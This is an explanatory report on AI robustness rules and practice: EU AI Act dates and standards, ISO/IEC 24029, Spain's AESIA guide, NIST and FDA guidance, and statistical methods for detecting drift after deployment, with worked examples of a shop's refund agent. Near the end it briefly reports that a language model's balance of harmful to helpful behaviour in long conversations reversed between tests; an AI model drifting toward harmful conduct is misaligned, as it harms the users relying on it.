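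### When the rules apply

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives two new dates:

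| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A company that buys a shortlisting system today therefore can't assume that the provider has tested it to the standard of Articles 9 and 15, but the company can ask for evidence of such testing in its contract.

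### The missing European standards

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the details that the Act leaves out. Following them is optional, but if a provider does, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

These standards are late. The Commission's original deadline was 30 April 2025, but by November 2025 the standards bodies expected to finish in early 2026. The main standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in development in December 2025.

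The Commission's research centre wants standards with a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors but are clear enough to guide providers in choosing tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible, because robustness means different things in different uses. The Commission's formal request is more flexible. It allows sector-specific standards, and where a standard can't cover every purpose, the Commission asks for at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to use them.

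The researchers propose keeping the general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding more detailed ones for each field. A standard for medical imaging, for example, could list the changes that hospitals' systems commonly face, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. The standards bodies would also run an online collection of recommended tests, to which providers could suggest additions. This would help because a benchmark can become outdated within months, while a standard takes years to revise.

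Providers have an incentive to suggest tests that their own products pass. The proposal limits this risk by treating their suggestions as information only until the standards bodies adopt them. Someone would still have to review the suggestions quickly, or the collection would become outdated too. Separate standards could also set contradictory rules for a product used in several fields, though the researchers argue that a common foundation would prevent this.

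### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers

An international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks already exists. The table shows its contents and its status in Europe in late 2025, according to Tamponi and colleagues.

| Part of ISO/IEC 24029 | Content | Status in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of ways to assess robustness | Adopted |
| 2 | Formal methods, which use mathematical proof | Not adopted |
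| 3 | Methods for testing against attacks and distribution shifts | Planned |

Part 1 describes three approaches. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls below its level on unaltered data, much as a retention ratio does. Formal methods prove that a property holds, but only under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The document lists many performance measures, such as accuracy and the share of real cases that a system finds, but as an overview it doesn't specify how much performance a system may lose.

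Part 2 helps engineers prove properties of a network, but they first have to decide which properties they need. For example, they might prove that an image of a car is still labelled "car" after any rotation of up to five degrees. The proof wouldn't show whether five degrees is enough for the roads where the network will be used.

A supplier that claims to follow ISO/IEC 24029 has therefore told a buyer little about how robust its product is. The buyer still needs to know which changes the supplier tested, what losses it allowed and what it found. The series also covers only neural networks, not other kinds of model such as decision trees. Tamponi and colleagues think that even the planned third part is unlikely to provide enough detail for different uses.

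### Spain's robustness guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a practical guide for companies to use until the harmonised standards are ready. The guide isn't legally binding and predates the Omnibus. It tells providers to set robustness goals, choose metrics, plan and run experiments, interpret the results and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, they improve the system or the tests and repeat the process. Each repetition gives the system another chance to pass by luck, so the provider should set its thresholds before testing and reserve new data for the final test. An annex lists possible metrics, but each provider must choose those that suit its system's purpose and risks.

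One of the guide's examples is a system that flags false reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks how the system's answers change. According to the guide, labeling a true report as false is especially serious because the report may then not get a proper response.

A single index would not show this difference. Suppose the provider tests 100 true and 100 false reports, and the changes alter ten answers. The share of unchanged answers is 95% whether the system wrongly rejects ten true reports or wrongly accepts ten false ones. The provider would also have to remove cases where a random change alters the report's meaning, such as "knife" becoming "flower".

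The guide's second example, a system that recommends employees for promotion, has risks that an index based on altered inputs would miss. If the system lacks information about some employees, it may rank them unfairly. The provider therefore has the system alert staff to incomplete records and produce an alternative ranking that uses estimates for the missing information. A slow computer could also disadvantage someone by delaying their score, so the provider includes processing speed in its robustness tests.

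AESIA recommends checking both local robustness, meaning behaviour around particular examples, and global robustness, meaning guarantees for every valid input. Global guarantees are realistic for some properties. For instance, an insulin pump can have a hard limit that keeps every dose within the manufacturer's recommendations. But Hornischer's example of handwritten digits showed that it can be impossible for any useful classifier to keep the same label under every small change to every image.

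Under the guide, providers should give users a way to see when performance falls below the documented limits after release. If the provider can't restore the promised level, it must correct the documentation and notify the organisations that use the system. The system should also alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe period. A limit on each type of failure is more useful here than a limit on an average, because staff need to know what has gone wrong.

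### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In March 2026, it also published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which draws on workshops with practitioners and a review of research to describe problems, but sets no requirements.

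According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, the report divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What organisations monitor |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system keeps doing its job |
| Operations | Whether the service and its infrastructure work reliably |
| Human factors | How people use the system and whether its output helps them |
| Security | Attacks and misuse |
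| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and internal rules |
| Societal impact | Large-scale consequences |

A robustness index mainly concerns the first category, and also the fourth if it includes attacks. It can't show whether staff have started to accept the system's answers without reading them, which would be a problem even if the answers were as accurate as before.

The report also identifies obstacles to monitoring. Organisations find it hard to detect gradual declines in performance, and their records are often scattered across several systems. For example, if an online shop's agent uses one company's language model and another's payment service, the shop may need records from both to find out why a refund failed. There are no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, few ways to share information about incidents, and too few specialists. A company that monitors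 an index will face most of these obstacles too.

Some US regulators have more specific expectations in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that uses AI. Under its final guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise certain future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

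For example, the manufacturer of software that finds lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The manufacturer would specify beforehand how many tumours the updated version must find and how many false alarms it may raise. If the new version met both limits, the manufacturer could release it without a new application. These limits apply only to that device and that change, so they aren't a general robustness score. In September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift.

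US banking regulators took a similar approach in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. Banks were to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what actually happened. The regulators left each bank to decide how much error was acceptable. They defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, a definition that fits a credit-scoring model much better than a chatbot that drafts letters to customers.

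### What practitioners want from an audit

Laws and standards leave much open, so auditors still need to know what a robustness audit should cover. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 people to rate them. Respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of the ratings, and every requirement had at least 72% support. The table shows some of the requirements that bear on the use of an index.

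| An audit or its framework should... | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 87% | 6% |
| Adapt the assessment to the field of use | 86% | 4% |
| Reassess robustness continuously or after relevant changes | 84% | 8% |
| Use standardised robustness metrics | 83% | 11% |
| Use standardised tools | 78% | 9% |
| Provide dashboards and charts | 77% | 9% |

Most respondents wanted standardised metrics, but this requirement also drew more disagreement than any other. In written comments, several supported common measures but warned against imposing the same tools or methods on every system. One respondent worried about overburdening low-risk systems, and another opposed reassessment after every minor change.

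Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that standards bodies should specify what evidence a robustness claim needs, rather than require a single test, metric or threshold. The comments support this advice, but the ratings don't test it directly. No question was about whether an audit should produce a single score, so someone who wanted one could have agreed with every statement in the table.

The sample is also a weak basis for claims about experienced auditors. The researchers invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and only 8% replied. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24. About 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had worked specifically on robustness audits or assessments.

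The wording may also have encouraged agreement. Each statement described something desirable without mentioning its cost, so respondents never had to choose between, say, independent auditors and more frequent tests. The differences between requirements are also small, and even with a random sample of 128 people, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings don't show that the requirements would improve a real audit.

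Two respondents pointed out that many AI systems depend on models and services from other companies, which auditors often can't inspect. The original list didn't cover this, so Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated yet. Under it, auditors should list these outside components, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state how their limited access restricts their conclusions.

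## How can drift be detected after release?

An organisation can look for drift in a model's inputs, in its outputs, and in its performance against the right answers. Performance matters most, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor it, but the right answers often arrive late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give three examples in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. A subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender sees a default months after it made the loan. Many organisations therefore monitor inputs instead, although Leest and colleagues note that input changes are only weakly related to performance losses.

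The table shows how the three signals can differ for the online shop's refund agent.

| Event | Inputs | Outputs | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More customers ask for exchanges, which the agent handles well | Change | Change | Stays the same |
| Customers start to dictate their messages | Change | May change | May fall |
| The shop shortens its return period but doesn't update the agent | Stay the same | Stay the same | Falls |
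| The provider replaces the model | Stay the same | May change | May rise or fall |

Outputs are easy to monitor. For example, the shop could track the share of messages that lead to a refund. If the outputs change while the inputs don't, the model or its set-up has probably changed, and the shop can check this with its fixed re-test set.

### The Population Stability Index

Banks may have to wait a year to see which borrowers default. In the meantime, they check whether current applicants still resemble those in the data used to build the model. The most widely used measure for this, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues report in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), is the Population Stability Index (PSI). The bank sorts cases into groups, such as income bands, and compares each group's current share with its share in the reference data:

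PSI = sum over all groups of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share ÷ reference share)

The two factors always have the same sign, so no group can lower the total. Suppose that the shop sorts its messages into three groups:

| Type of message | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Deliveries | 30% | 30% | 0 |
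| Exchanges | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The shop's 0.063 would not raise an alarm. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2 instead of 0.25. Yurdakul (2018) objected in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that organisations use such limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

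Other measures can lead to a different conclusion from the same data. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing each group's change by √(q × (1 − q)), where q is its reference share, and averaging the results with the reference shares as weights. They suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. The shop's messages score 0.15, so this measure would raise an alarm where the PSI doesn't.

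Neither measure accounts for how much harm a change does. When the share of the insurer's emails with typos or dictation errors rose from 20% to 30%, its model no longer met the pass mark, but that change gives a PSI of only 0.054. An organisation that knows its model's failure rate on each group can set its alarm at the share where the model would breach the pass mark, which is 25% for the insurer.

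### How sample size affects the PSI

Two samples from the same population never match exactly, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. Its average value in that case is approximately:

average PSI from chance alone = (number of groups − 1) × (1 ÷ reference cases + 1 ÷ current cases)

With ten groups and 200 cases on each side, this gives 9 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.09, which is almost enough for an alarm. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the full distribution, a scaled version of the chi-square distribution used in many statistical tests. Under this distribution, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in about 35% of such comparisons and 0.25 in only 0.3%. The table gives the values for ten groups and other sample sizes.

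| Cases on each side | Average PSI from chance | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

A limit of 0.1 therefore causes many false alarms in small samples, while in large ones it misses changes that are certainly real. The shop's 0.063 is also ambiguous without the sample size. With three groups, chance would produce a value at least that high 46% of the time if each side had 50 messages, but only 4% of the time if each had 200.

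Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and an expected count of at least five in every group. The PSI becomes infinite if a group is empty in one sample. A related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, avoids this by comparing both shares with their average. In the researchers' simulations with 200 cases in each sample, it produced slightly fewer false alarms than the PSI but detected a real change less often, in 27% of trials compared with 32% for the PSI.

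A separate PSI for each variable can miss a change in how the variables combine. Suppose that in both the earlier and the later data, half of the shop's customers are new and half write in French. Both indices are zero even if the customers who write in French were all established in the earlier data and are all new in the later data.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Many organisations raise an alarm when this probability, called the p-value, falls below 0.05.

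One common version, the permutation test, needs few assumptions. Software mixes the old and new cases, splits them at random into two samples and measures the difference between them, repeating this thousands of times. If only 2% of the random splits differ at least as much as the real samples do, the p-value is 0.02. The test works with any measure of difference, so organisations can also use it on embeddings of images or text.

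With enough data, a significance test detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.0015, so a test would raise an alarm at any usual significance level, although few people would call the customer base unstable. The population stability index (PSI) for the same change is about 0.0001. A large bank therefore needs a limit on the size of a change as well as a test of whether the change is real.

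### False alarms

An organisation that tests every day also gets more false alarms. If nothing has changed and each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 independent tests is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The organisation could divide the 5% by 30 and raise an alarm only when a p-value falls below about 0.0017. That keeps the monthly risk below 5%, but the tests then miss more real changes. It also doesn't work for monitoring without an end date, because there is no total number of tests to divide by.

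Factories have long used control charts to limit false alarms. An engineer records a figure each day during a stable period, calculates the mean and standard deviation, and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the figures follow a normal distribution, one will fall outside the limits by chance about once every 370 days.

Suppose the shop receives 500 messages a day, of which 20% normally concern exchanges. The standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the limits are 14.6% and 25.4%. If the share jumps to 30%, the chart will almost certainly show it on the first day. If it rises to 22% and stays there, each day has only a 3.5% chance of crossing the upper limit, so detection takes about a month on average. A cumulative chart, which adds up the daily deviations, would detect this change sooner.

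*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies control charts to medical images. Its simulations cover 60 days with 100 images a day and include changes from adult to child X-rays and from one hospital collection to another. These changes are abrupt, so the results provide little evidence about gradual drift.

False alarms also add up across charts, so a shop with 20 independent charts would get one about every 19 days. Regular patterns cause more false alarms, for example if customers return more goods every January. The stable period should therefore cover all the seasons, or the shop should compare each January with the previous one.

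### Sequential tests

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that an organisation can check as often as it likes. It ignores harmless changes, because it monitors the error rate instead of the inputs. The organisation first decides how much worse the model may become. The test then raises an alarm when:

lower limit on the error rate in use > upper limit on the original error rate + tolerated increase

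The test's lower limit allows for repeated checks. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerated amount, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen figure, such as 5%, whether the organisation checks once or every day for ten years. The test works without assumptions about the kind of drift, but it needs the correct answers for at least a random sample of cases.

The guarantee makes the test slower to react. Suppose a model made errors on 10% of 2,000 cases before release. A standard formula gives an upper limit of about 13% on its error rate. With a tolerated increase of 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the test has shown that the error rate in use is above 18%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend more refined formulas, which give tighter limits when the results vary little.

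The test can also be slow when conditions keep changing, because it tracks the average error rate since release, and a long good period can hide a recent decline. If the model makes errors on 10% of cases for 90 days and then on 25%, its average error rate passes 15% only after another 45 days, and the test needs more time to confirm it. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of them does. This finds recent changes sooner, but false alarms become likely again over a long period, so the organisation has to decide how often it can accept one.

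### When the mix changes and the model doesn't

A model's average score can fall without the model getting worse. Suppose the shop's agent scores 90 on refunds and 60 on exchanges, and refunds make up 80% of its work. Its overall score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. If the mix changes to half and half, the score falls to 75, even though the agent handles both kinds of request as well as before.

The shop can split any change in the overall score into two parts:

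mix part = sum over task types of (new share − old share) × old score

performance part = sum over task types of new share × (new score − old score)

Here the mix part is −0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = −9, and the performance part is zero. If the agent's score on exchanges had also fallen from 60 to 50, the overall score would be 70, a drop of 14 points, with 9 due to the mix and 5 due to performance.

The split depends on which figures the shop uses as weights. If it instead multiplied the changes in mix by the new scores and the changes in score by the old shares, the mix would account for 12 of the 14 points and performance for 2. Using the average of the old and new figures in both formulas gives 10.5 and 3.5. All three methods are arithmetically correct, so the shop should choose one in advance and keep using it.

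A change in mix can also hide a decline. Suppose the mix returns from 50/50 to 80/20 while both scores fall by 5 points, to 85 and 55. The overall score rises from 75 to 79, because the easier mix adds 9 points and the worse performance subtracts 5.

The performance part can still include changes in mix within a category. If exchange requests become more complicated, the score on exchanges will fall even though the model hasn't changed. The shop could divide exchanges into simple and complicated ones, but each group would have fewer cases and a noisier score.

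If a company updates the weights in a robustness index to match its own traffic, the index can change even when the model's robustness has not. With each update, the company should publish the index calculated with both the old and the new weights, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from the change in traffic.

### Inputs that drifted without a loss of performance

The Covid pandemic provided a natural test of drift detection in hospitals. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They monitored a model for detecting 14 findings. In March 2020, X-ray patterns that had been rare became common, and fewer patients came in with illnesses other than Covid.

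The researchers compared samples of 500 X-rays from different months, using a permutation test on image embeddings combined with the model's outputs. The test detected the start of the first wave and its end, though with a delay. The model's average AUC hardly changed.

An operator who took the alarm as evidence of worse performance would have been wrong, at least by that measure. But the AUC covered only the 14 findings, and software had extracted the reference answers from radiologists' written reports, so a stable average doesn't establish that the model served Covid patients well. Averages also hid changes in other experiments. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but scores on some individual findings changed more.

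The test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. The researchers created artificial drift by replacing part of a sample with X-rays of male patients. With 500 X-rays in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect that many images.

The test's sensitivity also varied between patient groups. It detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. Part of the reason may be that young patients made up only 6% of the original data, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share. But rarity can't fully explain the difference, because extra outpatients were harder to detect than extra inpatients even though outpatients were rarer. A hospital should therefore check that its monitor can detect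 changes in each group it cares about.

Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, while Podkopaev and Ramdas want alarms only for harmful changes. The better choice depends on how soon the correct diagnoses are known. An alarm based on errors is more informative if doctors confirm a diagnosis the same day, but if confirmation takes months, a change in the inputs is a useful reason to have experts label some recent cases now.

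Even then, input monitoring can reveal that the labelled cases no longer represent the patients, a risk Kore and colleagues point out. The shop faces the same risk if its staff always check 80 refunds and 20 exchanges. After the requests shift to half refunds and half exchanges, the staff's sample still gives a score of 84, while the agent's true score is 75.

### A changed relation that the monitors missed

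Concept drift can cause the opposite problem, a fall in performance while the inputs stay the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulated this with a survey on mental health in technology companies. The paper's model predicts whether an employee has sought treatment, and it relies heavily on one answer, about how much the person's mental health interferes with work.

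The researchers built a simulation that reproduces the statistical relations in the survey. They then weakened the link between that answer and seeking treatment in 20 steps, until it was half as strong. This represents employees who still struggle at work but increasingly try to help themselves. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

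None of the standard monitors gave a reliable warning. Two-sample tests on the three most important inputs never raised an alarm, and neither did a method that checks for unusual combinations of inputs. A monitor based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence compared all 22 inputs and raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points tested, including one where the link had weakened by only 5%.

The weakened link can't have caused those alarms, because the simulation changed who sought treatment and left the other answers unchanged. Lafrance and colleagues attribute the alarms to chance. A small, constant mismatch between the simulated and reference data may also have contributed, since a separate test on the employees' ages gave a p-value below 0.23 at all 21 points. Either way, an operator could not have used the alarms to tell when the model was failing.

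Monitoring precision directly worked only if the correct answers arrived quickly. The researchers assumed 300 cases a day and an alarm when precision fell by more than 5 points. The first alarm came after about 10 days when answers were immediate and after about 17 days when they were a week late. When answers were a month late, there was no alarm in the five-week simulation.

The researchers designed the change to leave the inputs untouched, so the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. In practice, a change in behaviour may also affect some inputs, which the monitors could detect.

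Such a simulation can also help an organisation decide what to monitor. Precision stayed consistently below 0.70 once the link had weakened by about 35%, although repeated runs put this point between 21% and 44%. Lafrance and colleagues also weakened the links for four other important inputs by up to half, and precision never stayed below the limit for long. A company using this model could therefore focus on checking, perhaps through a short survey, whether employees who struggle at work still seek treatment.

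### Estimating performance without the right answers

Several methods estimate a model's current performance from labelled cases collected earlier. Each assumes that some part of the situation hasn't changed.

Importance weighting estimates current accuracy by giving more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. Suppose the shop's agent was right on 95% of typed messages and 80% of dictated ones. If dictated messages now make up 40% of the total, the estimate is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89%. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed, so the estimate will still be 89% even if the shop shortens its return period and many of the agent's refunds become wrong.

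Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is 90% confident on average, its estimated accuracy is 90%. This assumes that its confidence still matches how often it is right, which may not hold for unfamiliar inputs.

Optimal transport pairs current cases with old ones and assigns them the old cases' correct answers. It assumes that the records have changed but the people they describe haven't, for example because a fault has deleted some of the data.

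Leest and colleagues showed how much these assumptions matter, using data from a music streaming service and a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. In one scenario, more of the users were inactive, and inactive users really are more likely to leave. In another, a database fault wrongly recorded half of the users as inactive. A third scenario combined both changes. The table shows the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

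| Scenario | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users behaved differently | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true and badly when it wasn't. When both changes happened together, the service would have done better to assume that performance hadn't changed.

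Leest and colleagues recommend reproducing the observed changes on old cases with known outcomes. The streaming service could delete activity records from the same share of old users, adjust the mix of users to match the current one, and run the model on the altered data. It could then repeat the test without the deletions to estimate how much performance it would regain if it repaired the database. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates. But the method works only for faults that the service's systems record, and it can't detect an unnoticed change in why people leave.

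No method that uses only inputs and outputs can detect every loss of performance. After the shop shortens its return period, customers may send the same messages and get the same replies as before, so the data are identical whether the refunds are right or wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that give a set of possible answers. If any kind of change is possible, no one can certify performance from unlabelled inputs, so someone has to label a sample of current cases.

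### Using a few right answers

A small labelled sample can correct an automatic estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model as a judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

estimated error rate = judge's figure for the unlabelled cases + (true error rate on the labelled cases − judge's figure for the same labelled cases)

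Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of 10,000 unlabelled messages. Staff then check another 200 and find errors in 12%, while the judge finds them in 9% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 3 percentage points lower than the staff's, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 messages is 8 + 3 = 11%.

With the 200 checked messages alone, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points either way. The combined estimate is more precise if the judge usually agrees with the staff. If it doesn't, the combined estimate is still correct on average, but it is only slightly more precise or may even be less precise.

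Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in a sequential test like that of Podkopaev and Ramdas, and keep its limit on false alarms without assuming anything about the judge's quality. In tests that included monitoring a language model, they report faster and more accurate detection than with existing methods.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a sequential test that needs no labelled cases after release. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods can limit false alarms only if certain assumptions about the model's confidence hold, and these are hard to check. Their own method needs a fresh random sample of labelled cases in every round. If staff check only the messages that customers complain about, the sample isn't random and the method's correction will be wrong.

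### What should happen after an alarm

An organisation should decide before release who responds to an alarm, how quickly, and who can switch the model off. Kore and colleagues want hospitals to have written guidance on this, because the possible responses range from retesting the model to retiring it.

Diagnosis should start with the data, because a broken data feed is often quicker to fix than a model. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats several recent enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. Retraining the model on these records would be wrong if the campaign was a one-off.

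Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one important input can do serious damage. Engineers should therefore start with the repair that would restore the most performance, even if the fault is small. Some monitoring methods also help diagnose the cause. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs, and when it raises an alarm, it distinguishes a changed relation between inputs and outputs from inputs too unusual to adapt to.

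While engineers look for the cause, staff can label a random sample of recent cases and run the fixed re-test set. With 400 labelled cases and an error rate of about 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the sample can confirm a large decline but not a small one. If a mistake could cause serious harm, the organisation should restrict the model before the results arrive. For example, the shop could send dictated messages to staff or require a person to approve large refunds. The organisation should also warn any other teams that use the model's output.

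The right response then depends on the cause:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A data feed is broken | Repair it and use a fallback in the meantime |
| The mix has changed but scores on each task type haven't | Recalculate the overall failure rate and compare it with the pass mark |
| The right answers have changed | Update the instructions or retrain the model, and update the answer key |
| The model or its settings have changed | Roll back to the previous version if it is still available |
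| Staff find no decline and no cause | Record the alarm and continue monitoring |

Rolling back to an older version helps only if the model or its set-up caused the problem. The older version would still receive the same dictated messages and apply the same outdated return policy.

The organisation should requalify the model after retraining it, or when the operating conditions no longer match those in the original decision. The insurer would have to requalify its model when unusual emails rose to 30% of the total, even though the model hadn't changed.

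After requalification, the organisation can replace its monitors' reference data. If it also replaces them between requalifications, it may miss slow drift. Suppose the share of exchange requests rises by 3 points a month, from 20% to 56% in a year. Comparing each month with the previous one always gives a PSI below 0.01, but comparing the end of the year with the start gives 0.59.

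## What if the provider changes the model?

The online shop's agent may run on a language model that another company hosts. The shop reaches it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The provider can change what runs behind the API at any time, so the agent's answers may change even if the customers' messages and the shop's own instructions stay the same. The score from the shop's qualification test may then no longer apply to the system in use.

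A deployed model's behavior can change for several reasons. The provider may replace the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or round them more coarsely to save money (quantization). A server fault can garble the output even if the weights are unchanged. The provider may also edit the standing instructions in its own product, or lower the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X on three occasions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

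### The ChatGPT study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave both versions the same tasks through OpenAI's API, with a low temperature and the default system prompt. In one task of the original study, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought this result to a wide audience.

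Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's default guess had changed but its ability had not.

In a revised version of the study, Chen and his co-authors used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on these numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labeled nearly 99% of them composite, so its accuracy was close to chance.

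The March version's 84.0% is well above guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The results probably differ because the studies used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of these have a prime factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version could have classified 16,450 as composite, for example, just because it ends in 0.

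The measured change therefore depended on which numbers were in the test:

| Test numbers | GPT-4 in March | GPT-4 in June |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites of all kinds | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Only composites without small factors | Very low | Very high |

The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. In March, asking for written steps had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same short replies, but argued that even the March version only listed possible divisors without dividing by them. The March gain suggests that the steps did help, at least with easy composites.

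Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and behaviour helps with diagnosis, because new instructions may restore a behaviour but not a lost ability. But they acknowledge that both kinds of change can affect users in very similar ways. If the shop's software relies on written steps and the model stops writing them, the software fails whether the model has lost the ability or only changed its behaviour.

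The two versions had different names, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI secretly changed a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case closer to the shop's problem. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single API name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

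### What to put in a fixed re-test set

The prime-number test shows the problem with a re-test set in which every item has the same right answer. If every message in the shop's set deserved a refund, an update that made the agent approve everything would raise its score to 100%. The shop should also include messages that call for a refusal, with easy and hard cases of both kinds, and report separate scores for refunds and refusals so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on the other.

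The shop should also record how often the agent gives each answer, how long its replies are and whether they are in the right format. Reply length alone would have revealed the change in GPT-4. Format needs its own score because a reply can be correct but unusable. In the ChatGPT study's programming task, code failed if the model added ordinary text around it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this marked the model down for an attempt to be helpful. A company that runs the code automatically would still want to know about the added text, but it could fix the problem by stripping that text out.

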